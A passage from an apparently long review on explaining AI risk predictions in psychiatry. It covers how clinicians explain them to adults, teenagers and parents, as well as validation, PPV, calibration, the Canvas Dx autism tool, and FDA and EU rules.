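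Predictions that help clinicians in experiments can also fail to help them in routine practice. Reader studies of head scans found large gains from AI, but EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 scans at one medical centre in 2021 in which AI did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or speed up their reports. Reader studies often include many abnormal scans, and the readers know they are being tested. Radiologists at work see mostly routine scans and may already be catching nearly all the bleeds.

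Written cases may also mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating the harm from wrong advice, because a clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis on a screen can't order another test or see how the patient is the next morning. But interruptions and fatigue in practice could make the harm worse. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to distrust the AI or stopped reading its explanations. Hardly any imaging studies measured what happened to patients.

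Written cases are especially unlike real patients in psychiatry. Jacobs and colleagues told their clinicians in a few lines which drug had failed, which medical condition was relevant and how long the illness had lasted. In a clinic, a psychiatrist has to get this information from a patient who may be frightened, forgetful or reluctant to talk. After seeing a chart of four contributing factors, she might ask about something she had missed, or she might decide she had already asked enough.

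## Explaining a model's output to patients, children and parents

A psychiatrist who has interpreted a risk score may still have to explain it to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends telling patients in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, and keeping the program's estimate separate from the clinician's recommendation. Although written for another specialty, this advice is a sensible starting point.

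A psychiatric patient may need to know five things: that the clinic used a model, what it predicted, how often it is wrong for people like her, what could change the result, and who decides what happens next. The prediction needs to be specific, since "risk of depression" could mean having depression now or developing it within a year. The error rate should be for people like her because overall accuracy can mislead. The Welsh model missed every affected Black child in the test data, so its overall accuracy would have misled a Black family.

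"What could change the result" is ambiguous. A patient's score can change because someone corrects a wrong entry, or because she answers the form differently even though nothing in her life has changed. Treatment may change her actual risk, but she can't learn from the model's explanation which treatment would.

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that patients need an account that explains in everyday language how their symptoms connect to causes they can understand. This is probably right, but a model that predicts depression contains no such account. The clinician has to supply it from her own assessment and make clear that it comes from her and not the model.

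Ankolekar (2026) reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty with health information, so plain language matters. But Zhu (2026), writing about labels for AI devices, notes that little research has examined what information patients want.

### People standing in for patients

Many experiments on explanations for patients ask members of the public to imagine being ill, but real illness may change the answers. New Atlas' *AI is everywhere in healthcare now* describes a survey of 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries. Of those in very poor health, 55.8% had a negative view of medical AI, compared with 6.6% of those in very good health. The survey took place in radiology departments and could not establish why views differed, but it suggests that healthy volunteers are a poor guide to how sick people will react to a prediction.

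*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports a study in which members of the public, standing in for patients, saw explanations of predictions from QCancer, which estimates a person's risk of cancer. One explanation was a SHAP chart. The other, shown as either a chart or text, used Occlusion-1, which removes one input at a time and records how the prediction changes. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But when the researchers accounted for format, only the text version did better than the SHAP chart, so participants may simply have preferred text to charts.

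These were people's own ratings of their understanding. Many of the measures Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list under "understanding" are also self-ratings, such as agreement that a bar chart is easy to interpret. Asking people to explain the result in their own words would be a better test.

The evidence on counterfactual explanations is mixed. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article, describes a study in which physicians and patient proxies judged clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. The article's summary calls the proxies "patients", which overstates what the study can show. The article is also a second-hand account of a study that measured satisfaction, so it is weak support for changing what clinicians tell patients.

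*Imaginative Thought*, a review, reports several hundred algorithms for producing counterfactuals. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people rated counterfactuals second lowest for how sufficient and understandable they were. Counterfactuals were among the most popular explanations in a scenario about a refused loan, where the applicant learned what job and income would have secured it. In a medical scenario, people responded well to explanations that contrasted the results of different causes. One possible reason for the difference is that a loan applicant can act on a counterfactual, whereas a patient cannot act on learning that her risk would be lower if her father had never been depressed.

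Satisfaction is a poor goal for an explanation, because an explanation of a wrong result can also satisfy people. In the skin experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, written reasons misled lay people most when the classifier was wrong.

### Trust, willingness and action

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, measured trust separately from willingness to act. They asked 1,185 American adults from an online panel to imagine six medical decisions, including whether to have a psychiatric evaluation because of risk factors for depression. The advice came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator, or a doctor with AI.

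Their regression results imply the following percentages for the depression scenario. These percentages are for a white man of the baby-boom generation with average scores on the other measures, and they leave out undecided and neutral answers. They assume that the source of the advice had the same effect in every scenario.

| Source of advice | Likely to have the evaluation | Trusts the source |
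|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 67% | 79% |
| Doctor with risk calculator | 69% | 74% |
| Doctor with AI | 66% | 62% |

Rossi and colleagues found that adding AI to the doctor's advice lowered trust by 17 percentage points but barely changed willingness to act. When they asked people directly which source they preferred, the largest group chose the doctor with a calculator, although people trusted the doctor alone more. A clinic that measured only trust might therefore drop a tool its patients prefer.

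The medical condition affected willingness much more than the source did. When the scenario involved the same man and a doctor with a calculator, willingness was 89% for sepsis treatment, 20 points higher than for the psychiatric evaluation. Stigma might explain the difference, but so might the obvious urgency of sepsis.

Rossi and colleagues conclude that patients prefer doctors who use explainable tools. The survey is weak evidence for that because participants never saw an explanation. They were told that a calculator's predictions are easy to explain and that an AI's predictions cannot always be explained. But calculators and AI also differ in familiarity and in how they use data, and those differences could also explain the preference. The participants were members of the public, and none had to decide whether to see a psychiatrist.

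People have clearer views about who should decide. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,330 American adults, of whom 56% would be comfortable with AI making healthcare decisions if a doctor could override them. Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. Thompson reports a 20-point gap between the 56% and the 36% of doctors who thought most of their patients would be comfortable. The two figures can't be subtracted, because one is a share of patients and the other is a share of doctors guessing what most of their patients think.

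### When the clinician disagrees with the model

A psychiatrist may have to tell a patient that a model flagged depression but that the psychiatrist disagrees. Madanay (2025) found that radiologists who recommend less testing than an AI may lose patients' confidence in their expertise, while those who recommend more may not. In an online experiment by Shannon (2026), a language model played the doctor in a simulated stress-management session. When an AI disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the doctor as lazier and felt more uncertain about them.

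If psychiatric patients react similarly, a clinician has a reason to go along with a model's flag even when she doubts it. Ankolekar points out that a clinician who has deferred to the AI may only be passing on its conclusion, so the patient no longer gets an independent opinion. It would probably help if the clinician gave her own findings first and the model's estimate second, but Madanay says researchers still have to test ways of telling patients when the clinician and the model disagree.

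Agreement between a physician and an AI can also mislead patients, because their trust will rise in the same way if both are wrong. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, most participants said that using AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in physicians. One had suspected that a virus was causing persistent stomach pain, but accepted the physician's view that diet was the more likely cause after the AI gave the same answer. Some also said that AI had put a physician's brief explanation into language they could follow. Participants were describing their own care, so the findings are more relevant than answers about imaginary illnesses.

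### One result for three readers

The following output is invented. The model estimates the chance that someone has depression now, and flags anyone above 0.20.

| Part of the output | Value |
|---|---|
| Average for the patient's age group | 0.08 |
| Poor sleep | +0.10 |
| Days missed from work or school | +0.07 |
| A parent treated for depression | +0.05 |
| Estimate | 0.30 |

Suppose the clinic tested the model on 1,000 people in the patient's age group. The model flagged 200 people, of whom 60 had depression. Another 20 people with depression were among the 800 it did not flag.

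An adult patient might hear:

> "We use a computer program that compares your answers and records with other people's. Of 100 people with an estimate like yours, about 30 have depression and 70 don't. The program also misses some people who have depression. It used your sleep, the days you've missed at work and your father's depression, but we can't tell from it whether any of these has made you ill. If something in your record is wrong, I'll correct it and run the program again. I'd like to hear how you've been, and then we can decide together what to do."

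For a 14-year-old:

> "A computer program compared your answers and some of your records with other people's. It can't read your mind, and this isn't a test you pass or fail. Out of 10 people your age with a result like yours, about 3 have depression and 7 don't. I don't know yet if you have depression, so I'd like to talk with you. One thing the program picked up is that you're not sleeping well, and lots of things can cause that. You can tell me if it got something wrong. Your parents and I will listen to what you want before we decide anything. Before I talk to them, I'll tell you what I'm going to say. If I think you're not safe, I'll have to let them know."

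For her parent:

> "A computer program has flagged that your daughter may need an assessment for depression. About 3 in 10 young people with a result like hers have depression, so this isn't a diagnosis. The program used her sleep, her missed school days and some family medical history, which I can discuss with each of you separately. It can't show that anything you did caused this. I'd like to talk with her alone and then with you. Then we'll discuss what to do, including what she wants."

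The last two versions do not mention the parent's depression. The daughter may not know about it, and a complete list of the factors the model used would disclose one family member's medical history to another. The clinician should still say that the program used other information, so that nobody thinks the list is complete.

Nobody has tested these wordings on patients. A clinic could start by asking each reader to explain the result in their own words, then rewrite any wording they misunderstood.

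### "Poor sleep raised your score"

This sentence may describe the chart correctly and still give the wrong idea. An adult might conclude that poor sleep caused his depression and that sleeping better will cure it. A 14-year-old might think it is her fault for using her phone at night, and her mother might think she should have enforced a bedtime. The word "score" adds to the problem, because children get scores at school for how well they have done.

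Clinicians can make the same mistake about causes. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes an AI that identifies a risk of sepsis, with an explanation that lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will be tempted to turn that into a causal story about the illness.

A safer wording would be:

> "People who sleep badly are more likely to have depression than people who sleep well, so the program gave a higher estimate. We can't tell from its estimate whether poor sleep is making you feel low, feeling low is keeping you awake, or something else is causing both."

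This wording makes a claim about patients, so the clinic has to check that it is true. Some inputs, like the questionnaire about the habit of agreeing, may be unrelated to depression. The clinic should compare rates of depression in patients who sleep well and patients who sleep badly before it tells anyone that the rates differ.

If the patient or parent seems to feel accused, the clinician can say that nobody is to blame, but saying so unprompted might suggest that someone is. Since the patient wants to sleep better, she can also offer help with sleep, without promising that it will treat depression.

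### What is different about children

Parents usually have to give legal *consent* to a young child's treatment. The child's own agreement is called *assent*. The age at which young people can consent for themselves varies by country and sometimes by treatment. Clinicians often have to explain the same result to a parent and a child who have different powers to decide. If a 14-year-old's parents can overrule her, it would be untrue to tell her that the decision is hers, but the clinician can tell her which parts she can decide, such as whether a parent sits in on the conversation.

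Parents and children may also give the model different information. Suppose the daughter in the example reports poor sleep but her mother says she sleeps well. The model's estimate is 0.30 with the daughter's answer and 0.17 with the mother's, which is below the cut-off, so whether the girl is flagged depends on whose form the clinic entered. A chart labelled "poor sleep" hides this, so it should show who gave each answer. The mother may not know that her daughter lies awake, or the daughter may have had a bad week. The psychiatrist should ask about the disagreement before explaining either estimate, taking care not to reveal the girl's private answers.

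Many children start treatment because adults insist on it, as the 2024 editorial on child psychotherapy pointed out. An explanation can then add to the pressure on the child, especially if a parent says that even the computer thinks she is ill. The clinician can reduce this risk by explaining the result to the child first and asking what she makes of it.

The label "high risk of depression" could also remain in young people's records for years, even though seven of every 10 flagged in the example do not have depression. Later clinicians might read ordinary teenage unhappiness as a sign of depression, and a later model might use the flag as an input. The record should therefore include the date, the estimate and what the assessment found. These concerns are based on how records work, and studies would have to follow flagged children for years to show how often such harm occurs.

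Evidence from young people is scarce. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* included texts for younger readers, but the AI was rewriting medical notes, not explaining a prediction. The 54 participants rated each text on a scale where 5 was the strongest preference for the AI's version over the original. The average was 4.30 for a text about post-COVID symptoms for adults, 3.46 for one about mental health for a child, and 3.41 for one about migraine for a teenager. The same people rated all the texts, so most were judging at least some meant for someone else. They answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly, which leaves little room to detect differences in clarity between wordings.

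Rossi and colleagues' youngest group were adults born from 1997 onwards. Their odds of saying they would follow the advice, rather than would not, were 39% lower than baby boomers'. The sepsis scenario involved deciding for a loved one in intensive care, which is a little like a parent's position. But none of the experiments described here gave an explained prediction to a child, or to a parent who then had to make a decision about their child, so clinics that introduce such explanations for children are relying on judgement.

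### When an explanation may do harm

The dangers described in this section are supported mostly by argument rather than data. For example, a man who believes that the authorities are watching him might learn that a program searched his records and singled him out. A detailed list of the entries it used may sound to him like proof. A clinician might reasonably postpone the details until the man is less frightened.

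Keeping the model secret could be worse. Rossi and colleagues note that American patients increasingly have access to their clinical notes and may come across AI risk scores there. A man who finds out about the program this way also learns that his psychiatrist hid it from him. She could instead tell him briefly that the clinic uses a program to help decide whom to assess, answer his questions truthfully, and save the full list for later.

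Suppose that five of every 100 people flagged by a suicide-risk model attempt suicide within a year. Telling a flagged patient "You are at high risk" may be accurate compared with other patients, but she could hear it as a prediction that she will attempt suicide, when 95 of the 100 will not that year. A low estimate could also do harm if it leads a family to ignore a patient who says she wants to die.

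Counterfactual explanations are especially risky here because patients can learn from them how to avoid being flagged. If a patient is told that the model would not have flagged her if she had answered "no" to a question about suicidal thoughts, and she fears being kept in hospital, she has a strong reason to answer "no" next time. The clinician should first ask about her suicidal thoughts, any plans and her immediate safety, and discuss the model afterwards if it still matters to her.

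The hospital survey and the skin experiment make these worries more credible, but neither measured harm to psychiatric patients. Researchers could randomly assign consenting patients to hear a brief or a detailed explanation of the model's estimate, then compare how much distress they report, whether they return, and what they are willing to disclose at the next appointment.

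## Validation, uncertainty and legal duties before clinical use

When a patient is told that 30 of every 100 people with her result have depression, that figure comes from testing the model on other people. An explanation of her score cannot provide it, and would be the same even if the true figure were 10. Before a clinic uses a model, someone has to find out how often it is wrong, for whom, and whether using it helps patients.

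### A good explanation for a false alarm

Suppose a health service wants a model to identify patients who will attempt suicide in the next year. Of its 10,000 patients, 50 will do so. The model's sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. Its specificity is 90%, so it correctly leaves 8,955 of the other 9,950 unflagged and flags 995 by mistake.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
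| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |

The share of flagged patients who will have the outcome is the *positive predictive value* (PPV):

PPV = 40 / 1,035 = 3.9%

A flag raises a patient's risk from 0.5% to 3.9%, but 96 of every 100 flags are false alarms. If each flag came with a persuasive explanation listing earlier self-harm, poor sleep and a recent discharge from hospital, the 995 patients flagged by mistake would get explanations as convincing as those of the other 40, and the PPV would still be 3.9%. Explanations could help only if clinicians used them to pick out the false alarms, and the experiments with wrong advice give little reason to expect that. Raising the specificity to 99% would help far more, lifting the PPV to 29%.

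Whether 3.9% is good enough depends on what the service does next. Zhou and Geng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety*, recommend a calculation called *net benefit*, which weighs the cases found against the false alarms:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients, and t is the lowest risk at which the service would think it worth acting. If the service would make 50 phone calls to reach one person who will attempt suicide, t is 2% and the net benefit is 0.0040 − 0.0995 × 0.0204, or about +0.002. If the response is a long assessment that the service would give to at most 20 people to find one such person, t is 5% and the net benefit is about −0.001, so the service would do better to flag nobody. Capacity matters too. Zhou and Geng point out that a school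 cannot use a model that marks 25% of its students as high-risk if it has no way to assess them.

### What a clinic has to test

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match what happens. Suppose the adolescent clinic's model gives 100 teenagers a risk of about 0.62, and 31 of them turn out to have depression. A SHAP chart would not reveal the error, and the AUC could still be excellent, because halving every score would leave the patients in the same order. Researchers check calibration by grouping patients with similar predictions and counting outcomes, or by fitting a line on the log odds scale:

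log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds predicted by the model

A well calibrated model has an intercept (a) of 0 and a slope (b) of 1. A slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low, which commonly happens when a model has learned chance patterns in its training data.

External validation can reveal failures that tests on the original data miss. The six-question ADHD scale produced far more false alarms in its second sample than in its first, although its questions and scoring stayed the same. The scale's readability did not prevent this increase, and a post-hoc explanation would not have either.

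Reports of subgroup results should include the counts behind the percentages. Crowley and colleagues' Welsh model missed every affected Black child in the test data, but there were probably only about nine. A model that finds one in three such children on average could still miss all nine by chance, so the result is alarming but imprecise. The model needs testing on a larger sample of Black children before anyone uses it on them.

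A clinic also has to keep checking the model after it starts using it, because its patients and record-keeping will change. But if flagged patients get help and fewer of them attempt suicide, the model will seem to raise more false alarms than before. The clinic therefore has to record what staff did after each flag as well as what happened to the patient.

None of these tests shows that the model helps patients. At minimum, Zhou and Geng require the model to change a decision in a way that improves safety, access to care, functioning or symptoms. The most direct test would be to randomly assign clinics to work with or without the model and compare their patients' outcomes. A third group of clinics, using the model with explanations, would show whether the explanations added any benefit.

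### When a model gives no answer

A model can also handle uncertainty by abstaining. Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, describe the usual method, which replaces a single cut-off with two:

- negative if p < t_L
- positive if p > t_U
- no result otherwise

Here p is the model's predicted probability. Ko and colleagues applied the method to an autism model that used ratings of home videos of 1,031 children. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the model's sensitivity was 66.5% and its specificity was 71.3%. With cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.75, the model gave no result for up to 30% of the children, and sensitivity rose to 74.5% and specificity to 78.8%. Ko and colleagues searched millions of pairs of cut-offs and reported the best pair's results on the same children, so the gain would probably shrink in a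 new group.

The best-known example is Canvas Dx, a program made by Cognoa to help clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 to 72 months. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short videos, which trained analysts score. A clinician answers a second questionnaire. A gradient boosting model combines the video scores with both sets of answers and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

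In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device*, Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022) tested the program at 14 sites in six American states. They enrolled 711 children whose parents or clinicians were worried about their development. Of these, 425 completed the study, and the pandemic prevented many of the others from finishing. A specialist diagnosed each child without knowing the program's result, and at least one other specialist had to confirm the diagnosis.

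| Result | Autism | Another condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| No result | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

The program gave no result for 290 children, or 68%. It was right about 119 of the other 135, or 88%. Its PPV was 80.8%, and 98.3% of the children with a negative result did not have autism. Sensitivity among these 135 children was 98.4%, but this excludes the 58 children with autism who got no result, nearly half of all those who had it. When they are included, the program identified 63 of the 122 children with autism, or 52%, which is the figure a parent needs to judge how likely the program is to identify an autistic child.

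That lower figure can also mislead. Megerian and colleagues write that without abstention the sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and the specificity to 18.5%. *App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics of Available Digital Biomarkers for Autism*, a scoping review, uses the same two figures to calculate an accuracy of 28%, the lowest of the four apps it compares. Both calculations count every "no result" as a mistake. Had the program been required to give a result every time, it would have got some of the 290 right, but the paper does not report how many.

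Megerian and colleagues also defend the abstentions by noting that 91% of the children without a result had at least one neurodevelopmental disorder. But 385 of all 425 children in the study, also 91%, had such a disorder, so the figure doesn't show that the program abstained more often in complicated cases.

The cut-offs reflect a policy choice as well as uncertainty. The developers agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the PPV should be above 65% and that at least 85% of negative results should be correct. They then tuned the program to meet both minimums while keeping the rate of abstention acceptable. According to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, Cognoa adjusted the cut-offs in 2023 so that more children would get a result.

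Salomon, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of the real world performance*, examined the first 254 prescriptions of Canvas Dx filled in ordinary practice. The program gave a result for 63% of the children, and its PPV was 92.4%, up from 80.8% in the trial. The base rate can explain the entire rise, because 55% of these children had autism, compared with 29% in the trial. The program returned a positive result for 110 of the 139 children with autism and 9 of the 115 without it. At those rates, the PPV would be 80% in a group where 29% have autism. Salomon and colleagues say the base rate may have caused some of the improvement.

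Their standard for a correct answer was also easier to meet. In the trial, specialists assessed the children, but here specialists judged from the same questionnaires and videos as the program, so a misleading answer from a parent could skew both results in the same direction.

In the same analysis, 12 of the 20 girls with a positive result in the trial had autism, compared with 51 of the 58 boys. Megerian and colleagues reported no significant differences between the sexes, but a Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.02, without correction for testing several groups. Autism is diagnosed less often in girls, so some of this difference in PPV is expected. A clinician should still be less confident in a positive result for a girl. In ordinary practice, PPV was 86% for girls and 95% for boys, a difference that could be due to chance.

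Salomon and colleagues also report that children got a positive result more than two years before the average age of diagnosis in the United States. This comparison favors the program because it accepts only children up to age six, while the national average includes people diagnosed much later. Nobody compared the children in the program with similar children assessed without it.

A program that returns "no result" can still give clinicians useful information. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* describes how the program now sorts children with indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. In Salomon and colleagues' data, 12.5% of the low group, 32.6% of the moderate group and 56.3% of the high group had autism. The last figure is 9 children out of 16, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%, and clinicians should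 see that range beside the word "high". Other programs show a margin of uncertainty around each estimate, as the Danish screening model did for its psychologists.

Abstention works only when the model's probabilities reflect how hard the case is. For a child unlike any in its training data, a model may give an extreme probability that is wrong, and two cut-offs on p will not catch the error. Children without a result still need a specialist, so the program can shorten the queue by no more than the share of children who get a result. That share varies by setting. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI device shortens autism diagnosis time* describes a study of 80 children in Missouri primary care in which 52% got a result, all of them correct. With only about 42 results, an error rate as high as 8% could still produce no errors.

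### The state of prediction for children's mental health

Canvas Dx is better tested than most similar tools. *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health* (Senior, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 studies, published from January 2018 to February 2021, of models that predicted later events such as a diagnosis, self-harm, violence or maltreatment.

| | Studies |
|---|---|
| New models published with external validation | 6 of 52 |
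| New models with at least 10 outcome events per candidate input | 16 of 52 |
| Studies reporting how well the model ranked people | 75 of 100 |
| Studies reporting calibration | 26 of 100 |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 2 of 100 |

The number of events per input is a rough guide to whether a study was big enough. A model built from 100 cases of self-harm with 50 candidate inputs has two events per input and will probably fit a lot of noise. The Welsh model had about 5,400 affected children and 158 inputs, or 34 events per input. That is above the traditional minimum of 10, but Senior and colleagues note that machine learning may need more than 200.

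They concluded that no model in the review was ready for clinical practice. The review is five years old, but newer accounts are hardly more encouraging. Crowley and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no tool for predicting children's mental health problems had reached clinical use, and Zhou and Geng still list weak external validation and limited calibration among the field's main faults. (Canvas Dx does not contradict them, since it helps to diagnose a condition the child already has.)

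Research on adults has the same gaps. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews of psychiatric models in which 20.0% and 29.9% of studies included external validation. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in 7 of 19 studies of models for choosing between antidepressants. The studies almost never reported calibration, and none used a formal explanation method. The highest accuracies came mostly from small studies that used brain or genetic data and had no external validation.

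*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review of 167 models, is more hopeful. Fewer than 10% had external validation, but those that did had a median C index (equivalent to AUC) of 0.81. The review concludes that pessimism about predicting suicide is not based on evidence. That is fair for ranking patients, but it doesn't answer the objection from base rates, because a model can rank patients well and still produce 25 false alarms for each true one. Most of the studies did not assess calibration, and over 80% of the models were not published in a form that others could test.

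### Is explainability necessary at all?

Researchers disagree about whether a well-tested model also needs to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against requiring explanations in medicine and found no consensus and no trend over time. Two writers had come to represent the opposing sides: London, who puts accuracy first, and Floridi, who would add explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice).

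London's side argues that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that they help. Opponents reply that a drug's effect carries over from a trial to other hospitals more reliably than a model's accuracy does. They cite a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

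Blackman and Veerapen argue that the remedy is openness about how developers built and tested the model. A clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data without an explanation of the output, and a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. They are right on this point, since a heatmap would not have made a badly lit image of an eye gradable.

Their treatment of informed consent is less convincing. They compare an unexplained AI result with an *idiopathic* diagnosis, which patients routinely accept even though the cause of the illness is unknown. But a doctor who calls an illness idiopathic can still say which symptoms and tests led her to the diagnosis. A patient with an unexplained AI result lacks those grounds. Their comparison with clinical guidelines has a similar weakness. Few doctors could reconstruct the evidence behind a guideline, but any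 of them can see which of its conditions the patient meets.

Blackman and Veerapen's most useful observation is that many arguments for explainability assume an unexplained model makes decisions alone. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but deny that it extends to a model whose output a clinician weighs with everything else she knows. Their position depends on the clinician's judgment remaining independent. But in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model made clinicians less accurate even though they were free to ignore it.

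Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing post-hoc explanation with *verification*, in which qualified experts test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes under agreed protocols. People could then rely on a model because of its record, without believing that they understood it. They also call for a firmer scientific basis for judging AI's claims, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical study of models without claims about the world outside them. The proposal is directed at explanations offered to win users' trust, not at readable models.

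Verification would be clearly better than an untested chart, but it can still miss faults. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective would have passed a comparison with real outcomes. Experts checking its predictions against medical knowledge might have caught the fault, if they had thought to look at patients with asthma.

Verification is also harder in psychiatry because experts can check a diagnosis only against other experts' diagnoses. A patient whose score rests on a wrong entry needs to see which entries the model used, even if the model has performed well over thousands of patients.

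The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Every use needs testing. Users also need an account of the model's inputs where records may be wrong, where past treatment may have distorted the outcomes, or where someone has a right to challenge the decision. They do not need one for a program that measures the volume of a brain structure on a scan, because a radiologist can repeat the measurement by hand.

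### American law

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision support software depends partly on whether a health professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), replaced a 2022 version and keeps four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The fourth condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not rely mainly on the software.

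A program that reads brain scans or EEG therefore remains a device however well it explains itself. So does one that gives recommendations directly to patients, because, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out, the exemption covers support for professionals. Several law firms have summarised what the fourth condition involves:

- According to Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.
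- Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the professional should see relevant information about the individual patient, including what is not known.
- Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition, and that the FDA has not defined "time-critical".

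The FDA has also relaxed its rule on software that gives a single recommendation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the agency will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Under the exemption, a developer who makes the basis of a recommendation reviewable can avoid the FDA review that would have examined its accuracy. If that basis is presented as a post-hoc chart that doesn't reflect how the software produced the recommendation, the clinician can't use it to review the recommendation. Hospitals that buy exempt software should therefore ask the developer for the validation results.

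The FDA reviewed Canvas Dx as a device. In an April 2025 clearance letter, the agency approved a plan that lets Cognoa adjust the cut-offs, retrain the model and add questions without a new application, provided that it follows agreed testing procedures (FDA, 2025). This is sensible for a program that should improve with data, but it means the figures from the 2022 trial may describe an older version than the one a clinic is using.

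A separate 2024 federal rule, known as HTI-1, required vendors of certified health record software to give users information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data, known risks, external validation, fairness and maintenance. It set no minimum standard for performance. In December 2025 the office responsible for the rule proposed removing the disclosure requirements, so a hospital that wants this information would be wise to require it in the vendor contract.

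### European law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output. The article does not prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method.

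These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Medical devices count as high-risk under Annex I instead, so a depression model sold as a medical device would normally fall outside Article 86. Annex III does include some health tools, such as systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. If a decision based on one of these systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can ask what role the AI played and what the main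 elements of the decision were.

Data protection law may reach further. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough, so a counterfactual explanation is a plausible way to comply. Just handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator sees the material and decides how much to disclose.

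A post-hoc explanation that merely sounds reasonable would not meet the "actually applied" requirement. But the right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and a psychiatrist who uses a score as one consideration among several is making the decision herself. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if its recipient draws strongly on it. Neither case involved healthcare, but by the same reasoning a clinic that refers everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it might owe its patients an explanation, while one whose staff really deliberate might not. The duty would depend on how far staff rely on the score, which few clinics measure.

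### What a study report should disclose

Researchers already have detailed checklists. Zhou and Geng list TRIPOD+AI for reporting prediction models, PROBAST+AI for judging their risk of bias, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI for the plans and results of trials, and CHART for studies of chatbots that give health advice. A reader deciding whether to use a model in a psychiatric clinic needs at least these facts:

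| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which decision the model supports, who makes it, and what happens after each possible output |
| Patients | Their ages, the setting, how many dropped out, and how common the outcome was |
| Correct answer | Who decided it, and whether they saw the model's inputs or output |
| Inputs | When staff recorded them, and which ones reflect an existing clinical suspicion |
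| Comparison | Results for a readable model, a standard questionnaire or usual care on the same patients |
| External validation | The places and dates, and the number of patients who had the outcome |
| Errors | Counts of true and false positives and negatives at the chosen cut-off |
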